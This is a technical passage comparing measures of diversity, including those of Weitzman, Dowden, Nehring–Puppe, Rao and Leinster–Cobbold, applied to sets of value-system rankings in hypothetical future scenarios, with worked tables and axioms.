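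However, any measure that avoids this effect while using the same distances for pairs gives the middle power, gwkb, no value. Suppose that a pair's diversity is d0 plus the distance between its members, and that gwbk cannot contribute more when gkwb is present than when it is absent. Then gwbk adds at most 1 to {gwkb, gkwb}, so all three powers together have a diversity of at most d0 + 2. But {gkwb, gwbk} already has a diversity of d0 + 2 without gwkb. The middle power therefore adds nothing, and its destruction would count as no loss.

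Nehring and Puppe's own measure for items along a line follows the second option. It sums the gaps between neighbours, here 1 + 1, so the middle power adds nothing. In *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, Dowden (2018) objects to a similar result for evolutionary trees. In his example, a species lies on the path between two others, so it adds nothing to the length of the branches that connect them, even though it is very different from both.

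Which option is better depends on what one wants to preserve. On each pair of goods, at least one of the other two powers agrees with gwkb, so losing it would not eliminate any preference between two goods. But neither of the others shares its whole ranking, so someone who cares about whole value systems would lose one of the three. This makes Weitzman's choice more reasonable than the counterintuitive example suggests, though it is less clear that the middle power should count for a full 1.

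### Whether value systems ever form a tree

The defect would hardly matter in practice if distances between value systems were nearly ultrametric. Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, expect this to be rare in any application. They see no reason why even genetic distances between species should be ultrametric, and the crane distances are not.

In their account, a tree requires nested features, which means that if an item has two relevant features, one must be a more specific version of the other. "Christian" and "Cathar" are nested, since every Cathar was a Christian, but "religious" and "egalitarian" are not. A religious egalitarian shares one feature with a religious defender of hierarchy and the other with a secular egalitarian, and no single tree can give each pair its own branch. Values seem to recombine this way all the time.

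The survey distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated fit a tree better for some sets of countries than for others. For Canada, the United States and China, the two largest distances are 0.150 and 0.135, so they nearly fit a tree. For Sweden, Colombia and the United States, they are 0.261 and 0.115. The sum for this set is 0.217 or 0.363, depending on the order in which the countries are added, so a large part of its apparent diversity could come from how one handles order.

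An analyst can make value systems fit a tree by choosing a suitable distance. For example, let two rankings be 3 apart if they differ in first place, 2 apart if they first differ in second place, and 1 apart if they first differ in third place. This distance is always ultrametric. It might suit civilizations that devote nearly everything to their highest priority and use lower priorities only to break ties.

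With this distance, the competitive powers are 1, 2 and 2 apart, and their diversity is d0 + 3 in every order. The two-bloc future also has a diversity of d0 + 3, and the four-way future has d0 + 9. The competitive future ranked last among the three multipolar futures in the earlier table, but it now ties with the two-bloc future. Tree-shaped distances remove the problem of order, but they can also change how futures compare, so the analyst needs a reason to believe that values have this structure.

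### The axioms of Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu

Another way to defend a diversity function is to show that only that function satisfies a few plausible conditions. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001), in *The Measurement of Diversity*, tried to do this for Weitzman's ranking of sets. They considered only which sets are more diverse, not how much more.

Their theorem uses three conditions:

- **Simple monotonicity:** a pair is at least as diverse as another pair exactly when its members are at least as far apart.
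- **Independence:** the order of two sets doesn't change if each gains a new member that is equally far from its own set, provided that each newcomer is the most closely surrounded member of its enlarged set.
- **Link indifference:** in certain cases, a set of three is exactly as diverse as a pair whose distance equals the largest distance among the three plus the smallest.

Link indifference is the most disputable condition. It makes the competitive future as diverse as a pair that is 3 apart, such as wkbg and kbgw. Someone who thinks the middle power should add nothing would consider the competitive future only as diverse as a pair 2 apart, and so must reject link indifference. The theorem therefore doesn't independently answer the complaint about rising contributions, because it assumes the disputed result for three members.

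Given a sufficiently rich universe of items, only one ranking meets all three conditions, and it scores a set by removing members one at a time. Each step finds the member with the smallest distance to another member, breaking ties by the next-smallest distances, then records that smallest distance and removes the member. When one member is left, the set's score is the sum of the recorded distances.

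Bossert and colleagues claim that this sum always equals Weitzman's function with d0 set to 0, and Bossert and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2002 paper. It is true for up to three members, but four rankings are enough to refute it:

| | wkbg | kwbg | wgkb | gkwb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wkbg | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| kwbg | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| wgkb | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| gkwb | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Both wkbg and kwbg have a nearest neighbour at distance 1. The next-smallest distance is 2 for wkbg and 3 for kwbg, so the procedure removes wkbg and records 1. It then records 2 for removing either wgkb or gkwb, and 3 for the last pair, for a total of 6. Weitzman's function gives 7, which comes from removing kwbg first instead. That removal also adds 1, but the remaining three are at distances of 2, 2 and 4 from each other, so their diversity is 6 and the total is 7.

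The mistake in the proof is assuming that removing the more closely surrounded member of the nearest pair always leaves the more diverse set. In this example, doing so removes one of the two members that are farthest apart in the table.

The difference also changes the ranking, because the procedure ties these four powers with the two-bloc future at 6, while Weitzman's function ranks them above it. The procedure also gives 6 to the three powers without kwbg, so losing kwbg would not lower its score, though it would lower Weitzman's by 1. The axioms therefore support a different ranking from Weitzman's, and in this example a worse one for anyone who wants every distinct value system to count. The procedure and Weitzman's function still agree whenever the distances are ultrametric.

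### The cost of exact computation

Calculating Weitzman's function directly requires finding the diversity of every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each new member. Thaon d'Arnoldi, Foulley and Ollivier (1998), in *An overview of the Weitzman approach to diversity*, applied the method to 19 European cattle breeds, which have about 524,000 subsets. Thirty doctrines would have about a billion, which is manageable. But the 80 countries in the survey data have about 10²⁴, and a computer that handled a billion subsets per second would need nearly 40 million years to get through them.

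Weitzman's tree theorem shortens the computation. At each step, we only need to consider removing one or the other member of the closest pair, because one of those two removals always gives the largest total. In the competitive future, we can use the pair {gwkb, gkwb} and ignore the removal of gwbk. Each step then has two options instead of one for each member of the set, but the number of paths can still double with each member added.

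Probably no method can compute Weitzman's function quickly for every large set. *Towards Tractability of the Diversity of Query Answers* (2024) proves that the computation is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the set's size would yield such methods for a huge class of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The result holds even when each item is a list of five entries and the distance between two items is the number of entries that differ. The calculation could therefore be intractable for a questionnaire with just five questions, if the questions allowed many different answers and there were many respondents.

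The procedure of Bossert and colleagues is fast, so this is another sign that it can't always give Weitzman's number. Its result is still useful as a lower bound, as is the sum from any other order. Livestock researchers also use approximations. *Analysis of conservation priorities of Iberoamerican cattle based on autosomal microsatellite markers*, for example, used an exact program and ran an approximate algorithm on 13 groups of breeds, with a range of thresholds to check that the results were coherent.

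Computing Weitzman's function for a few dozen doctrines is a minor problem compared with finding credible distances between them. Computation becomes a serious problem if the units are individual people, or if the analyst has to repeat the calculation for many possible sets of survivors.

### Dowden's alternative

Dowden's main complaint about Weitzman's function is that some distances can have no effect on its value, such as the middle distance in a set of three. For example, wkbg and bgwk are 4 apart. Adding bwkg, which is 2 from both, gives a diversity of d0 + 6. Adding kbwg instead gives the same value, even though it seems to add more variety, being 2 from wkbg but 4 from bgwk.

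Dowden proposes four basic axioms. Adding a member must increase diversity unless it duplicates an existing one. Increasing any distance without reducing another must increase diversity. Small changes in distance must not cause jumps in diversity. Changing the unit of distance must not affect which set is more diverse. Weitzman's function fails only the second axiom, because increasing a distance never lowers the function's value but sometimes leaves it unchanged.

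Dowden's recursion meets all four:

$$D(S) = f(S) + \max_{i \in S} D(S\setminus i)$$

D is the distance between the two members for a pair and 0 for a single member. f(S) replaces the distance to the nearest neighbour with a number that depends on every distance in the set. One choice is the harmonic mean, which is the number of distances divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For the competitive future, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so f is 3/(1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. The most diverse pair contributes 2, so D is 3.2. In the example where Weitzman's function couldn't separate the two additions, adding bwkg gives 6.4 and adding kbwg gives 7.

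But Dowden found that this recursion can favour sets with uneven distances. Three items that are all 1 apart score 2, while three with distances of 1, ½ and 1½ score about 2.3, because the longest distance has such a large effect. He therefore adds a fifth axiom: if the newcomer's distances to two existing members have a fixed sum, diversity should be higher when those distances are more equal.

Weitzman's function also violates this axiom. To the set {wkbg, kbwg}, we can add either bgwk, which is 4 from each, or bgkw, which is 5 from wkbg and 3 from kbwg. The function gives d0 + 6 with bgwk and d0 + 7 with bgkw.

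Dowden proves that the natural extension of the fifth axiom to larger sets contradicts his first three axioms. This extension compares the newcomer's distance to each member with its average distance to all of them. Duplicates of one member pull that average towards the newcomer's distance from that member, although by the first axiom they should not affect diversity.

His final proposal merges pairs of items until one item is left. Each step picks a pair at random, with probability inversely proportional to their distance, so closer pairs are more likely to be picked. The step adds the pair's distance to a running total and replaces the pair with a single item, whose distance to every remaining item is the average of the pair's distances to it. The diversity is the average total over all possible choices.

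In the competitive future, each of the pairs at distance 1 has a probability of 0.4, and merging it leads to a total of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The pair at distance 2 has a probability of 0.2 and leads to 2 + 1 = 3. The average is 2.6. With d0 set to 0, the measures compare as follows:

| Future | Weitzman's function | Dowden's recursion | Dowden's merging measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
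| Competitive | 3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Two-bloc | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Four-way | 10 | 10.5 | 9.9 |

Under the merging measure, the middle power in the competitive future contributes 0.6, compared with 1 under Weitzman's function. Under both of Dowden's measures, a value system's contribution can still rise when another is present. For example, gwbk adds 1 without gkwb, but with gkwb it adds 2.2 under his recursion and 1.6 under merging. Dowden could not prove that the merging measure meets his first two axioms for sets of more than three, though all his experiments suggested that it does.

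Later work has kept much the same requirements. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) calls for a measure that rises with every distance, gives a higher value when a new item is added than when a duplicate is, and changes continuously. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) presents a measure with all three properties for Euclidean distances, the straight-line distances between points in any number of dimensions.

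Kendall distances between rankings are not always Euclidean. For example, wkbg and kwgb are 2 apart, and kwbg and wkgb are each 1 from both of them. In a Euclidean space, kwbg and wkgb would both have to lie at the midpoint between wkbg and kwgb, but they are 2 apart from each other. Taking the square root of every Kendall distance makes the distances Euclidean, because each ranking can then be represented as a point with one coordinate for each pair of goods. It also shrinks large disagreements relative to small ones, so reversing four pairs counts only twice as much as reversing one.

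## Measures built on realized attributes or rough similarity judgements

Weitzman and Dowden both start from a table of distances. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start a step earlier, from the features that make items alike or different. They give each feature, or attribute, a weight, and define the diversity of a set as the total weight of all the attributes that at least one member has:

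$$v(S) = \sum_{A \cap S \neq \varnothing} \lambda_A, \qquad \lambda_A \ge 0$$

Here A is the set of all items that have a particular attribute, and λ<sub>A</sub> is the attribute's weight. Each attribute counts once, no matter how many members have it.

Suppose the attributes are the twelve possible comparisons between two goods, such as "ranks welfare above growth", and each has a weight of 1. Any single ranking has six of them, so the locked-in future scores 6. In the competitive future, all three powers rank growth above everything else and welfare above beauty, which makes four attributes. They disagree about whether knowledge ranks above welfare and whether it ranks above beauty, so both orders of each pair count, which brings the total to 8.

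### Why contributions can't rise

A newcomer adds the weight of its attributes that no existing member has. Enlarging the set can't add to those attributes, and no weight is negative, so the newcomer's contribution can't increase. For example, gwbk adds one new comparison, beauty above knowledge, to a world that contains only gwkb, and it adds the same one if the world also contains gkwb. Under Weitzman's function, the presence of gkwb raised the contribution of gwbk from 1 to 2.

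The weights also show what causes that rise. Nehring and Puppe point out that every function that gives each set a number, and gives the empty set zero, corresponds to exactly one list of weights, if weights may be negative. For the three competitive powers, Weitzman's function corresponds to this list:

| Attribute belongs to | Weight |
|---|---|
| gwkb only | 1 |
| gkwb only | 2 |
| gwbk only | 2 |
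| gkwb and gwbk, but not gwkb | −1 |
| All three | d0 − 1 |

The weights add up to d0 + 3, as they should. When gwbk joins gwkb alone, it adds its own 2 and the −1, for a net gain of 1. If gkwb is already present, the −1 is already in the total, so gwbk adds the full 2. Weitzman's function therefore behaves as if gkwb and gwbk shared a feature whose presence made the world less diverse, and such a feature is hard to think of. The twelve comparisons avoid this problem, but, as noted earlier, gwkb, the middle power, adds nothing under them.

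Nehring and Puppe define the distance from x to y as the diversity x would add if y were the only other member. This is the total weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks. With the twelve equally weighted comparisons, it is the Kendall distance, and the base value is 6. The triangle inequality always holds, but the distance is the same in both directions only if all items have the same value on their own. For example, if "ranks growth above welfare" had a weight of 3, gwkb would add 5 to a world containing only wkbg, while wkbg would add 3 to a world containing only gwkb.

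### Nested attributes and Weitzman's simple rule

If the attributes are nested, like "Christian" and "Cathar", the formula reduces to Weitzman's rule that a new member increases diversity by its distance from its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour then has every attribute that the new member shares with any other member, so the others make no difference. Nehring and Puppe also prove the converse, that a diversity function built from non-negative weights obeys this rule only if its attributes are nested.

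In this case the weights can even be read off the distances. For any attribute A that some items lack, and any item x that has it,

$$\lambda_A = \min_{z \notin A} d(x,z) - \max_{z \in A} d(x,z)$$

Each branch of a family tree is an attribute, and its length is the attribute's weight. In the earlier tree, wkbg and kbwg are 2 apart and both are 4 from bgwk, so the attribute that wkbg and kbwg share has a weight of 4 − 2 = 2.

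### When a table of distances is enough

Thirty doctrines have 435 pairwise distances but more than a billion conceivable attributes, so an analyst would much rather work from distances. Nehring and Puppe show that, if the value of each single item is known, distances determine the diversity of every set, and greater distances never reduce it, when the family of possible attributes is acyclic. Under a mild technical condition, this holds only when the family is acyclic.

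A family of attributes has a cycle if three or more items can be arranged in a ring so that each pair of neighbours shares an attribute that no other item in the ring has. Trees have no cycles, and neither do attributes that form intervals on a line, such as ranges of body weight. Rankings do have cycles, and wkbg, wkgb, kwgb and kwbg form one. Only the first two rank welfare above knowledge, only the second and third rank growth above beauty, only the third and fourth rank knowledge above welfare, and only the fourth and first rank beauty above growth.

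Questionnaires have the same problem. If each value system is a string of yes/no answers, the possible strings are the corners of a hypercube, which is a cube generalized to any number of dimensions. Nehring and Puppe consider this model especially suited to social diversity, where researchers often classify people by two-way distinctions. They use it to show what distances can miss.

Suppose there are four questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

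1. Does the suffering of animals matter as much as that of humans?
2. Should some wilderness stay untouched for its own sake?
3. Should the living accept poverty for the sake of later generations?
4. Do promises to the dead still bind?

Three peoples answer four binary questions with 0000, 0011 and 1010. A planner can save one more people, either 0110 or 1001. The three peoples differ from one another on exactly two questions, and each candidate also differs from each of them on two, so all the distances in the resulting set are 2 whichever candidate the planner saves. Weitzman's function gives d0 + 6 in both cases, and any other function of the distances alone must also give a tie.

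But none of the first three peoples thinks that wilderness should stay untouched. Adding 0110 gives each of the eight possible answers to the four questions at least one supporter, while adding 1001 still leaves nobody who believes in preserving wilderness. Nehring and Puppe call the set with 0110 unambiguously more diverse.

That verdict depends on giving equal weight to attributes of the same kind. If we also count combinations of answers, such as yes to both the first and third questions, the two sets tie on combinations of two answers (18 each), three answers (16 each) and four answers (4 each), so their counts differ only because of the missing answer about wilderness. However, the set with 1001 contains every combination of answers to the questions about animals and later generations, while the set with 0110 contains only three of the four. Someone who cared mainly about how people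 combine those two concerns could reasonably choose the set with 1001, though the planner needs to look at the answers themselves to make either choice.

### Van Hees's impossibility results

Distances also make it difficult to state general rules for how adding a member affects a set's diversity. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004), which studies how much freedom of choice a set of options offers, examines a condition that sounds harmless. If two sets are equally diverse and the same item is added to both, the set further from that item should become more diverse than the other. If one set was already more diverse and the item is at least as far from it as from the other, it should remain more diverse.

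Four rankings are enough to produce a contradiction if all single-member sets count as equal and the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest member. Moving welfare down one place at a time from wkbg gives kwbg, kbwg and kbgw. Each ranking is at distance 1 from the next, and the distances add up along the row.

Suppose kbwg is added to {wkbg} and to {kbgw}. Its distance is 2 from the first set and 1 from the second, so {wkbg, kbwg} is more diverse than {kbwg, kbgw}. Adding kwbg, which is at distance 1 from both of these larger sets, must preserve that ranking, so {wkbg, kwbg, kbwg} is more diverse than {kwbg, kbwg, kbgw}. But if kwbg is added first and kbwg second, the same reasoning makes {kwbg, kbwg, kbgw} the more diverse set.

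Van Hees found similar contradictions using the distance to the furthest member and, under a slightly stronger condition, using a mix of the nearest and furthest distances. Adding up the distances to all members avoids this contradiction but rewards near-copies. If two opinions lie at 0 and 10 on a scale, an opinion at 5 has a total distance of 10 from them, while one at −0.1, almost identical to the first, has 10.2. When van Hees also required that a near-copy never contribute more than an option far from all the others, the sum and the average both failed.

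Counting attributes shows why the original condition is too strong. In both {wkbg, kbwg} and {kbwg, kbgw}, the nearest neighbour of kwbg is at distance 1. The first set already contains every comparison that kwbg makes, so kwbg adds nothing. In the second set, no ordering ranks welfare above beauty, so kwbg adds 1. How much an ordering adds depends on which comparisons the set lacks, and this can't always be inferred from its distance to the set. Weitzman's function violates the condition too, since it rates {wkbg, kbwg} 1 higher than {kbwg, kbgw}, but rates them equally once kwbg is added to both. Van Hees took his results as support for developing approaches like Nehring and Puppe's.

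### Eight ways to count preferences

The attribute approach needs a list of attributes, and Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, offer eight lists for sets of rankings. They leave the weights open and ask only when an additional ranking makes a set more diverse. If every attribute has a weight of 1, the running example scores as follows:

| Model | Attributes | Locked-in | Competitive | Two-bloc | Four-way |
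|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Ranks a given good first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Condorcet | Ranks one given good above another | 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Rising rank | Has a given good among its top k | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Rank | Has a given good in exactly kth place | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Increasing rank difference | Has one good at least k places above another | 10 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Rank difference | Has one good exactly k places above another | 6 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
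| Top alternatives | Has a given set of goods as its top k | 3 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Cardinality | Is a given ranking | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The four-way future ranks first or ties for first in seven of the eight models. The order of the competitive and two-bloc futures varies much more across the models. The two-bloc future ranks higher in five, ties in one and ranks lower in two.

Ammann and Puppe consider the plurality and Condorcet models the two basic ones, but both too coarse to use alone. In the plurality model, a ranking with a familiar first choice adds nothing, even if it is the only one that reverses some other comparison. In the Condorcet model, any ranking and its exact reverse together contain every possible comparison, however many goods there are. The two-bloc future therefore has the maximum score of 12, and adding the other 22 rankings of the four goods wouldn't raise it. Cardinality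 has the opposite weakness, since a third growth-first power counts as much as the first holder of gbkw.

The rank difference model even puts the competitive future first. The three powers in that future order their lower three goods differently, which produces many different gaps. For example, growth is one, two or three places above knowledge, depending on the power. The four-way cycle repeats the same gaps, and three of its four civilizations put welfare exactly one place above knowledge. If the attribute is "at least k places above" instead of an exact gap, the competitive future falls back to third. It is hard to see why anyone would value the exact gap in itself, so the first-place result is probably a reason to reject this list of attributes for value systems rather than a finding about the competitive future.

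### Counting goods that nobody can rule out

Another simple measure is the number of Pareto-optimal goods. A good is Pareto-optimal if there is no other good that everyone ranks above it. The competitive future has one, growth, because all three powers put it first. The two-bloc and four-way futures have four each. This count is attractive for someone who wants to know how many priorities are still in contention.

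Ammann and Puppe reject this count because a ranking's contribution can rise as the set grows. Suppose there are only three goods, welfare (w), beauty (b) and knowledge (k), and the ranking wbk joins a world that holds only wkb. The count stays at 1 because welfare is still everyone's first choice. If the world also holds kbw, adding wbk raises the count from 2 to 3, because wbk is the first ranking to place beauty above knowledge.

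In terms of attributes, the count gives a weight of −1 to "does not rank welfare last" and to the matching attributes for the other two goods. The approach excludes negative weights, so the count can't be a diversity function in this sense. But this argument will only persuade someone who already accepts that contributions must never rise. Beauty becomes a live option only when both kbw and wbk are present, because kbw ranks it above welfare and wbk ranks it above knowledge. Someone who values live options might therefore accept rising contributions, but they would then be measuring the range of defensible outcomes rather than the variety of value systems.

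### Frequencies

All eight models treat a ranking held by one person the same as a ranking held by a billion. Ammann and Puppe call this a major limitation, but consider it justified for a committee that is small compared with the population it represents, or if the population holds the different preferences in roughly equal numbers. A whole civilization is unlikely to meet either condition. Every model gives the two-bloc future the same score whether the blocs are equally large or one has 99 per cent of the resources.

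Research on elections must account for repetition, because several voters may submit the same ranking. Karpov argued that this problem needs its own framework. He compared the ten essentially different ways in which three voters can rank three alternatives and used plausible conditions to sort them into seven levels of diversity. None of the earlier indices he examined reproduced this order, so measuring diversity is difficult even in this small case once the number of people behind each ranking matters.

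### Rough judgements of similarity

Specifying precise weights and distances may require more knowledge than anyone has. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, expect most biologists to accept that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but not that the first difference is exactly twice the second. There is even less reason to expect agreement on such a ratio for value systems.

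Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu's method is the least demanding, since it requires only a judgement of whether two items are similar. As Bossert and colleagues describe it, the score is the smallest number of groups into which the set can be sorted so that every two members of a group are similar.

In the running example, the result depends on how far apart two rankings can be and still count as similar:

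| Similar if at most | Competitive | Two-bloc | Four-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apart | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 apart | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 apart | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 apart | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The civilizations in the four-way future are 3 or 4 apart, so a small change in the threshold turns four separate value systems into one group. The four-way future then goes from having twice as many groups as the two-bloc future to having half as many. The method ignores degrees of similarity, so two dissimilar items score 2 whether they are slightly over the threshold or complete opposites. Van Hees objects that this makes a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom of choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

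The score can also stay the same when value systems are lost. With a threshold of 2, any two of the three competitive powers could disappear without changing it. This may be acceptable if "similar" means "replaceable", but it violates the earlier requirement that every distinct value system should count for something.

Bervoets and Gravel use more information, a ranking of all pairs from most to least dissimilar. They count one set as more diverse than another if its most dissimilar pair is more dissimilar than the other's. By the Kendall distance, the most dissimilar pairs are 6 apart in the two-bloc future, 4 in the four-way future and 2 in the competitive future, so the two-bloc future comes first. Weitzman's function put the four-way future first. Only the order of the distances matters, so doubling or squaring all of them doesn't change the result, but a distance that orders the pairs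 differently can. By the top-weighted distance, the two-bloc and four-way futures each contain a pair 8 apart, so they tie.

This rule is the only transitive ranking of sets that meets three conditions. The first is that pairs rank by their dissimilarity, and the second is that adding members never reduces diversity. The third is more disputable. It requires that if a set A is at least as diverse as B and C together, as B and D together, and as C and D together, then A is at least as diverse as all three together. For example, let A be two value systems that are 5 apart, and let B, C and D each be one civilization from the four-way future. Any two of these civilizations are at most 4 apart, so A is more diverse than any pair of them and must therefore be at least as diverse as all three. Applying the condition again extends this to all four civilizations. Several moderate differences can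 therefore never outweigh one larger difference.

If only the largest distance matters, adding options between the two extremes does not increase diversity. In Bervoets and Gravel's example, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel between two cities, so a traveller who can only walk or take the train has as diverse a choice as one who can also drive or cycle. They call this result somewhat counterintuitive. Van Hees similarly objects that a country that permits only the two most extreme opinions would offer as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything in between.

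As a partial remedy, Bervoets and Gravel suggest breaking ties by comparing the second most dissimilar pairs, then the third, and so on. Every set then counts as more diverse than any smaller set within it, so a world with all 24 rankings of the four goods would rank above the two-bloc future. The four-way future would still rank below it, because its largest distance is smaller, so there is no tie to break. Nehring and Puppe conclude that weighing many moderate differences against a few large ones requires numerical distances. Bervoets and Gravel's rule doesn't use numerical distances, but it still settles that trade-off by giving the largest difference absolute priority.

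### The burden of choosing weights

The attribute approach handles the trade-off with weights, which someone has to choose. A universe of n items has 2ⁿ − 1 conceivable attributes, one for every non-empty group of items. For the 24 rankings of four goods, that is 16,777,215 attributes. Giving them all the same weight doesn't help, because the diversity of a set would then depend only on how many rankings it contained. This is a form of the ugly duckling theorem.

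The analyst therefore has to exclude most attributes in advance, and Nehring and Puppe recommend doing so with a general rule instead of one at a time. One rule they defend allows attributes to combine with "and" but not automatically with "or". If "is a mammal" and "lives in the ocean" both matter, counting "is a mammal and lives in the ocean" makes sense, while "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" seems artificial. For questionnaires, this rule leaves only the attributes that specify yes, no or either for each question. With four questions, that is 3⁴ = 81 of the 65,535 conceivable attributes.

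An analyst can check whether this restriction matches their judgements. Suppose one people, y, agrees with x and z on every question where x and z agree. Once y is in the set, adding z should not change how much x would contribute. If an analyst thinks it does, some attribute outside the 81 must matter to them. If the analyst also assumes that the questions are independent, the weight of each combination is the product of separate weights for its parts. The analyst then needs only three weights per question, 12 in total, but can no longer give a combination special importance of its own.

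Even with a short list of attributes, the choice of weights can decide which set counts as more diverse. Ammann and Puppe consider using both pairwise comparisons and placements at exact ranks as attributes. For three goods, {wkb, bkw} realizes all six comparisons but only five of the nine possible placements, since knowledge is second in both rankings. The set {wkb, kbw} realizes six placements but only five comparisons, since both rankings put knowledge above beauty. If every attribute has a weight of 1, both sets score 11. If comparisons have a weight of 1.1 and placements a weight of 1, the first set scores 0.1 higher, and if the weights are swapped, the second set does.

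## Taking shares and the scale of similarity into account

Suppose wkbg comes to govern 97 per cent of the four-way future, and the civilizations that hold kbgw, bgwk and gwkb keep 1 per cent each. Weitzman's function ignores shares, so it still gives d0 + 10. A measure of how varied that world would be has to take shares into account.

### The expected distance between two random draws

Rao's quadratic entropy, which *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* dates to 1982, is the average distance between two random draws from a population:

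$$Q = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of value system i. The two draws can produce the same value system, and the distance is then zero. In the two-bloc future with equal shares, the draws come from different blocs half the time, so Q is half of 6, or 3. In the four-way future, the second draw is equally likely to be at distance 0, 3, 3 or 4 from the first, so Q is 2.5. The competitive future scores 0.89. Rao's measure therefore ranks the two-bloc future above the four-way future, the reverse of Weitzman's ranking.

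If wkbg has 97 per cent of the four-way future, Q falls from 2.5 to about 0.20, because nearly all pairs of draws are then two copies of wkbg.

When every distance between different items is 1, Q is the probability that two draws differ. *Biodiversity survey and estimation for line-transect sampling* identifies this as the Gini–Simpson index. Desmet and colleagues calculated the same probability for each of their survey questions.

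With Kendall distances, Q is the probability that two draws disagree about a pair of goods, summed over the six pairs. This probability is highest, at one half, when the population splits evenly on the pair, so Q can't exceed 3. The two blocs reach that maximum, and so does a world divided equally among all 24 rankings.

Like the average distance between members, Rao's measure can rise when a value system is lost. If a middle power with wgbk takes a share m of the world equally from the two blocs, Q becomes 3(1 − m²), which falls from 3 when m is 0 to 2.67 when each of the three has a third.

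### Diversity and polarization in elections

Researchers who study elections have run into the same problem. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) examines an index that measures how evenly voters split on each pair of candidates, averaged over all pairs. Hashemi and Endriss had studied it as an index of diversity, and others had treated it as an index of polarization. The index is highest both when half the voters hold one ranking and half hold its reverse, and when every possible ranking has equally many voters. Faliszewski and colleagues conclude that it measures disagreement, which both situations share.

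They separate the two by asking how well a few rankings can represent everyone. Let κ<sub>k</sub> be the smallest possible total Kendall distance from the voters to their nearest representative when there are k representative rankings. With one voter for each value system, the totals are:

| Future | κ₁ | κ₂ | κ₃ | κ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Two-bloc | 6 | 0 | – | – |
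| Four-way | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

In the two-bloc future, a second representative removes all the remaining distance. In the four-way future, it removes less than half. Faliszewski and colleagues use this drop to measure polarization P, and the whole series of totals to measure diversity D:

$$P = \frac{2(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)}{nm}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\kappa_k}{k}$$

where n is the number of voters and m the number of pairs of candidates, here 6 pairs of goods.

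| Future | Diversity D | Polarization P | Rao's Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Two-bloc | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Four-way | 0.58 | 0.33 | 2.50 |

The four-way future is now the most diverse, and the two-bloc future is as polarized as possible, so its high Q comes from polarization. Both indices also depend on the groups' shares, because a larger group has more voters. With 97 voters for wkbg and one for each of the other three rankings, D falls from 0.58 to 0.02.

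Faliszewski and colleagues tested the indices on 292 elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters each. They measured how far each election was from models of perfect agreement, diversity and polarization. The correlation between each index and the distance from its model was stronger than −0.9. This confirms that the indices behave as designed, though it can't show that the models capture what people mean by diversity. The indices are hard to compute exactly, and the researchers would like a better way to compare elections with different numbers of voters and candidates.

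Their measure of polarization assumes two camps. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026), which studies elections where voters approve candidates instead of ranking them, acknowledges that three or more united but opposed groups could also count as maximally polarized, but leaves an index of that kind for future work. The four-way future consists of four such groups, so its score of 0.33 may understate how divided it is.

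### The effective number of value systems

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of measures in 2012 that combine shares with similarities. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, explain it through a species' "ordinariness", which is the expected similarity between that species and a random individual. For value systems, the ordinariness of i is

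$$o_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

where Z<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Diversity is the reciprocal of average ordinariness:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i\, o_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order q, which can be any number from 0 upwards, controls how much rare value systems matter, and they matter most at order 0. At order 1, the formula divides by zero, so one uses its limit as q approaches 1. At order 2, the average is an ordinary mean, so diversity is 1 divided by the expected similarity of two random draws. As q grows, diversity approaches 1 divided by the ordinariness of the most ordinary value system.

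The result is an effective number. If n value systems have equal shares and nothing in common, the result is n for every order. A score of 2 therefore means the world is as diverse as one with two equally large and completely dissimilar value systems.

Percentage changes in the effective number are meaningful. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes a plague that wipes out 90 per cent of species but lowers Shannon entropy, a popular index of diversity, by only 17 per cent. If the species were equally common and completely dissimilar, the effective number would fall by 90 per cent.

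The order q can decide which of two futures counts as more diverse. Let similarity be exp(−d), and suppose that wkbg has 70 per cent of the four-way future and each of the others has 10 per cent. At order 0, the four-way future scores 3.21 and an evenly split two-bloc future scores 2.00. At order 2, the four-way future scores 1.86, less than the two-bloc future. Leinster and Meckes recommend plotting diversity against q for each community. If one curve is above the other throughout, the comparison doesn't depend on the order.

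Diversity of order 0 also depends on shares, unless different value systems have nothing in common. With shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, the four-way future scores 1.69 at order 0, down from 3.58 with equal shares. Each small civilization is somewhat similar to wkbg, which is so common that this similarity alone makes the small civilizations fairly ordinary.

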